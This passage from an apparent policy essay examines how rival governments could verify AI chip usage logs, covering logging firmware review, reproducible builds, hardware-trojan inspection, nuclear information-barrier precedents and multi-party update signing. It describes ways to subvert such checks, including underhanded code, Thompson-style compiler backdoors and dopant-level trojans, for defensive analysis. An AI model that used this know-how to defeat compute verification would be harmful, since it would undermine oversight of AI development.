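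The same arithmetic applies to records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that checking 3,200 randomly chosen hashes would have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreported 0.1% of all the hashes.

### Does the log still add anything?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One is security features on the chip, and the other five are outside it: network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer could be enough by itself if fully developed, which suggests that a verifier with good outside evidence might not need a chip's log. They also argue that several layers together would reinforce one another, so outside evidence might make even a weak log useful.

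The log is hardest to justify when outside checks are strong. A verifier who can rerun the declared work can count its operations directly, and the owner could sign a written declaration that commits it to a figure as firmly as the log would. The chip's signature adds something only if corrupting the chips is harder for the owner than lying in the declaration.

But the available outside checks are too imprecise to replace an on-chip count. Power readings could fail to expose a false log even if the real total were nearly four times the logged one, whereas NVIDIA's tensor counters matched the predicted totals almost exactly when nobody interfered with them. Baker and colleagues also expect on-chip features to eventually have the smallest margins of error.

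With a power check, the verifier has less need to trust the chips when a run is far below the limit. Suppose a log shows 10²⁴ FLOP, from chips averaging 40% of peak. On the A100 figures, even the loosest power check would cap the real total at 3.8 × 10²⁴. That is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the verifier could accept the log without fully trusting the chips. If the log showed 9 × 10²⁴, the same check would allow a real total of up to 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, so the verdict would depend on whether the owner had tampered with the chips.

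## Can governments that distrust each other check the logging firmware?

When a logged total is close to a legal limit, the verdict depends on the chip's own logging firmware. The verifier's government fears that this firmware under-reports usage, while the owner's government fears that it sends secrets abroad or can shut down the chips. If the manufacturer is based in one of the two countries, its word will not reassure both governments.

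China has already raised the owner's fear in public. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the US government had let sales resume about two weeks earlier. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said NVIDIA had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and it demanded an explanation with supporting documents. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that by mid-August Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work.

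In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its chips contain any of the three. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. NVIDIA prefers software that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

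The Clipper Chip is a good argument against secret access and remote shutdown, and a weaker one against a meter that both governments have examined and that can only report a count. But China had no way to test NVIDIA's denial, because the firmware is closed and only NVIDIA can sign it.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have meanwhile moved towards requiring part of what China fears. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had diverted them to a forbidden country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections.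 Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

The March version also required a rule obliging someone to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence of tampering. Under an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, the rule "may include" this duty but does not have to.

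The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes a hearing the same day at which NVIDIA's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China.

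NVIDIA's position has also shifted. It launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as optional monitoring software. According to Faisal, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software, and that it could track processors for US government audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could build the tracking. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which is much closer to a kill switch.

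These measures don't count FLOP, but they give Chinese officials reason to suspect that any new American firmware is part of the tracking programme. Those officials would therefore need to be able to inspect a usage logger from the start. They would have to check the source code, the compiled program, the copy each chip loads, the boot ROM and the circuit.

### Source code

The first step is for experts from both sides to read the code together. This is realistic for a dedicated logger of a few tens of kilobytes, but not for firmware the size of GSP-RM.

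Even short programs can deceive a careful reader. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write code that looked innocent but misbehaved. In 2015 its organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, set a disarmament problem in which entrants had to write a routine that compared a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and could be made to report a false match. In Linus Åkesson's winning entry, two files each looked correct on their own but used the same name for numbers of different sizes, so one part of the program misread the data that the other had prepared.

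A formal proof is a stronger check. The reviewers write down mathematically what the program must do, and proof software confirms that the code does it for every possible input. For a logger, three properties would cover most of both governments' fears:

- The total in each entry equals the difference between two readings of the meter.
- Nothing influences the entry except the meter, the clock, the chip's identity and settings, and the verifier's nonce.
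- The logger can't write to any register outside its own block.

The verifier needs the first property, and the owner needs the other two, which rule out firmware that leaks model weights or stops the tensor cores.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification, a proof that took roughly 20 person-years. A logger could be smaller. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA appears to have already formally verified some of the security logic on its GPUs' control processors, so the company would have some experience to build on.

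A proof shows only that the logger meets its specification. If both sides left timing out of the specification, a logger could satisfy all three properties and still leak secrets by slightly delaying its entries. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

### From source code to binary

Chips run a compiled binary, so reviewers must confirm that it came from the source code they read. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) calls a build reproducible if the same source and tools always give a bit-for-bit identical result. Each government could then compile the logger on its own computers and compare hashes. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a compiler inserting the date, and engineers have to remove each cause. The manufacturer adds its signature after compiling, so the comparison has to exclude the signature.

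Britain's experience with Huawei shows why inspectors need a way to confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. From 2010, engineers with British security clearances examined Huawei's network equipment at a centre in Banbury that the company paid for. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, including a build process too disorderly to give general assurance that the code in British networks was the code the engineers had read. British officials did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state. In general, people reviewing source code cannot always tell a deliberate flaw from a careless one.

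Identical binaries can also share a hidden flaw if both governments use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson described this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His compiler inserted a back door when it compiled the login program, and reinserted its own malicious code when it compiled a new version of itself, so the source of both programs looked clean. David A. Wheeler's remedy is to compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to compile the source again, and compare the output with the original compiler binary. A back door would go undetected only if both compilers contained it. Rival governments are well placed to do this because each can supply a compiler that the other had no part in making.

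### The binary on each chip

Attestation gives the verifier a hash of the firmware a chip has loaded, which the verifier can compare with the hash of the agreed binary. A public, append-only list of approved hashes adds protection against a special version made for a few chips, because a chip's log entries count only if its firmware's hash is on the list. The list is stored as a tree of hashes, so its operator can prove that a release is included without sending the whole list. For 1,024 releases, the proof needs ten hashes. An operator could still show different lists to different governments, but they would notice as soon as they compared the top hash of the tree.

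Apple already runs a system of this kind for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its phones. When it announced the service in 2024, Apple promised to record the hash of every production build in a public list, and to make phones refuse to send data to a server whose attested software was not on that list.

The record makes a malicious release visible, but someone still has to examine the release. The record also relies on the chip reporting the hash of its firmware correctly, which depends on the boot ROM.

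### The boot ROM

A manufacturer can publish the ROM's source code, as open root-of-trust projects do, and both governments can build it and compare the result with what is in the chip. The ROM can hash itself, but a ROM containing different code could still return the expected hash. Reading the bits from the silicon is safer. In a mask ROM, the manufacturer sets the bits through the physical layout of the circuit, and a laboratory that has opened the chip can often read them under a microscope.

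A readout of the ROM may still be incomplete. NVIDIA could correct the Tegra X1's ROM in the factory by setting fuses, so an inspector who read only the ROM would have missed those changes. The comparison therefore has to include any patches stored in fuses, for every chip the verifier relies on.

Reviewers should see the firmware before the chips are made. Any flaw they find in the ROM afterward can't be fixed, and the two governments may be the only ones who know about it.

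### The circuit

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Regardless of the firmware, a trojan in the meter could make it miss some of the pulses, and one elsewhere could give an outsider control. To look for trojans, a laboratory removes a chip's layers, photographs it with an electron microscope, and compares the images with the design files.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) ran an unusually complete public test of this method on four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features. One team made 40 small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the real chips, and a second team looked for the differences. The second team found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million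 cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip.

The result is encouraging for small, older chips but much less so for an H100, which is made on a process several generations newer than the one where the misses occurred. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were grouped into cells of ten, the same false-alarm rate would produce about 2.7 million false alarms across the chip and about three in a block of 9,000 cells.

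Imaging time also favours inspecting a small block rather than the whole chip. Suppose a microscope needs one pixel for every five nanometres and records ten million pixels a second. Imaging one layer of the H100's 814 square millimetres would take 38 days, and the chip has more than a dozen layers. A one-millimetre-square block containing the meter and logger would take about 67 minutes per layer. Inspectors could realistically examine that block on many chips, but the rest of each GPU would stay unexamined. The verifier might accept this if the inspection also covered the wires from the tensor cores to the meter. The owner's government would still have to worry about a back door elsewhere on the chip, as it does with any imported GPU today.

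Some trojans change no visible shapes. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how a factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors and leave the wiring as designed. Their example weakened a random number generator, which could let the attacker guess a chip's keys, even though the generator's output still passed standard tests. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but this took extra work.

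The comparison also can't reveal a trojan in the design files themselves, because the silicon will match them. Experts therefore have to review the design just as they review source code. Open designs such as OpenTitan help, but they describe only the circuit's logic. The chipmaker turns this logic into a physical layout using a factory's cell library, which is normally confidential, and inspectors would need access to both the layout and the library.

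Petrie and Aarne suggest avoiding some of this with an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user sets after manufacture. Its regular structure should be easier to compare with images, and the configuration can be public. The user can also choose at random between configurations that do the same job, so the manufacturer cannot know which part of the chip will handle the count. This could work for a guarantee processor, but the meter inside the accelerator would still need fixed circuits.

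### Reviews that companies already accept

Microsoft has let governments, including China's, read Windows source code under a programme that began in 2003. Like the Huawei centre, the programme shows that companies will let a government that distrusts them inspect their closed code if the market is large enough. NVIDIA had a similar incentive in China in 2025, when it hoped to sell hundreds of thousands more H20 chips there.

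The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, has a programme closer to what a logger needs. It launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, or S.A.F.E., in 2023 with support from Google and Microsoft. A manufacturer chooses a security company from an approved list and gives it the firmware's source code. The reviewers publish a short signed report with the hash of the firmware they examined and any unresolved problems. A cloud company can then compare that hash with the one its own devices attest to, without seeing the source.

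This combines several of the steps above, but it was built for customers and suppliers who broadly trust the same reviewers. The manufacturer pays for the review. The first approved companies were Western, and a Chinese official has little reason to believe a report from a firm that an American company hired. An agreement could keep the report format and require each side's experts to review firmware with the same hash. Open roots of trust need no such arrangement, because anyone can review them without permission.

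### What nuclear inspectors worked out

Nuclear arms control has dealt with the same two fears for decades. An inspector wants evidence that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the owner cannot let the inspector see the radiation data because it would reveal the warhead's design. A device called an information barrier takes the readings, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The inspector fears that the light will always be green, while the owner fears that the device is storing or transmitting the data.

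One option is for the governments to build the equipment together. Russian engineers built an information barrier for plutonium measurements with help from American laboratories and demonstrated it in 2009. Britain and Norway began jointly designing one in 2007, using parts simple enough for both sides to examine.

Random selection protects against a device that differs from the agreed design. One side supplies a batch of identical units, and the other picks some at random to use and some to take home and dismantle. The supplier cannot know which units the other side will dismantle, so altering any of them risks exposure. A unit that has been near a warhead stays with the warhead's owner, because it might contain secrets.

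In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reduced the problem by building a prototype barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered early home computers. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. Its designers could not have foreseen this use, so units made decades ago are unlikely to contain a trojan meant to defeat the barrier.

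A signed hourly total works like an information barrier, since it reveals one number and hides the details. Joint design carries over too, if the logger is a separate block. Random selection also carries over, because each government could take chips from a shipment before anyone installs them, when they hold no secrets. If every chip had the same trojan, examining one would be enough to find it. If only 1% had it, a 95% chance of finding it would require examining 299, by the sampling arithmetic used for tampered chips. Those chips would cost about $9 million at $30,000 each, and the examination would destroy them.

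The meter can't be on a chip as old and simple as the 6502, because it has to be on the same advanced chip as the circuits it counts. An H100 has about 23 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Only the signing could move to a separate processor, which could be made on a 40-nanometre or older process, where Puschner and colleagues found every change. Inspectors would then need to examine only the meter and its connection on the advanced chip. However, the count would have to leave the GPU, so the meter would have to authenticate each reading, and a dishonest owner could attack the link.

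Custody also differs, because both sides watch an information barrier while it is in use, which may be for a few minutes, whereas a logger would spend years in the owner's building. If a sample of chips passes inspection, that shows the chips were sound on delivery, but seals and later inspections have to cover the years after that. Ansari adds that requiring such hardware is feasible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and that this concentration may not last until the hardware is ready.

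### Who may approve an update?

All this checking is wasted if the manufacturer can replace the logger the following week. Petrie and Aarne would have the guarantee processor accept an update only if enough pre-specified parties had authorised it. The boot ROM would hold hashes of their public keys and count the valid signatures before starting the firmware. Different rules give different parties the power to cheat and to obstruct:

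| Signatures required | Who could install dishonest firmware | Who could block a security fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer, or a government that can compel it | The manufacturer |
| Manufacturer and the verifier's government | Those two together | Either of them |
| Manufacturer and both governments | Only all three together | Any one of them |
| Any three of five governments | Any three | Any three |

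For two rivals, only the third rule addresses both fears. The second would leave China, for example, exposed to an American company and the American government acting together. A three-of-five rule works only if no three of the governments are close allies.

The third rule slows repairs. If both governments took 30 days to review a fix, 10,000 chips working at the rate in the sample entry could reach the EU's threshold during that time. Both governments could usually find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, and either could exploit the delay or cause one.

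Keeping the logger separate from the GPU's other firmware reduces the number of fixes that both sides must sign. NVIDIA could repair GSP-RM without asking any government, provided that GSP-RM had no access to the count. If the logger itself had a flaw, inspectors or outside meters could monitor usage until both sides had signed the fix.

No government must be able to stop a chip by withholding its signature. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposes compliance firmware that several parties sign together and renew through periodic broadcasts. If chips needed these renewals to keep working, any government whose signature was essential could shut them down by refusing to sign. The memo also proposes that chips permanently disable themselves after tampering, and mentions nanothermite, which would burn the circuits. Such features are meant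 to enforce rules on future use. A log only has to record past use, and Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for that. Approved logging firmware should therefore never expire, and the verifier's only sanction inside the system should be to reject the log entries. Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that change the approval rule itself. These updates should require every party's signature, because otherwise a majority could remove the other parties from the approval process.

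### Does publishing the firmware help attackers?

An attacker with the source code can look for flaws without having to extract and decode the binary. This helps people with little money or time the most, but it matters less for the attackers a usage log has to withstand. A state that owns thousands of the chips can spare some to take apart, and Buhren and Krachenfels decrypted AMD's firmware with inexpensive equipment. Secrecy would then mainly hinder the verifier and independent researchers, who might otherwise have reported the flaws. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers have worked on this principle since.

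The two governments could also delay publishing the code until they had reviewed it privately, fixed any flaws they found, and put the repaired version into use. Apple's cloud service follows a similar schedule. It records the software's hash immediately and promises to release the software within 90 days.

Physical defences are harder to check. Petrie and Aarne observe that makers of tamper-resistant hardware commonly rely on secrecy, because attackers have a greater advantage against physical defences than against cryptography. They found only four devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection, and little public information about how any of them detects intrusion. An owner who knew where every sensor was could plan a route around them. But the owner's government would be right to distrust an enclosure full of secret electronics around its own chips. One compromise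 is to publish the design of every component that can read or send data, and to randomise the positions of simple tamper sensors in each unit. Both sides would then know the design, but would have to open a particular enclosure to learn its layout.
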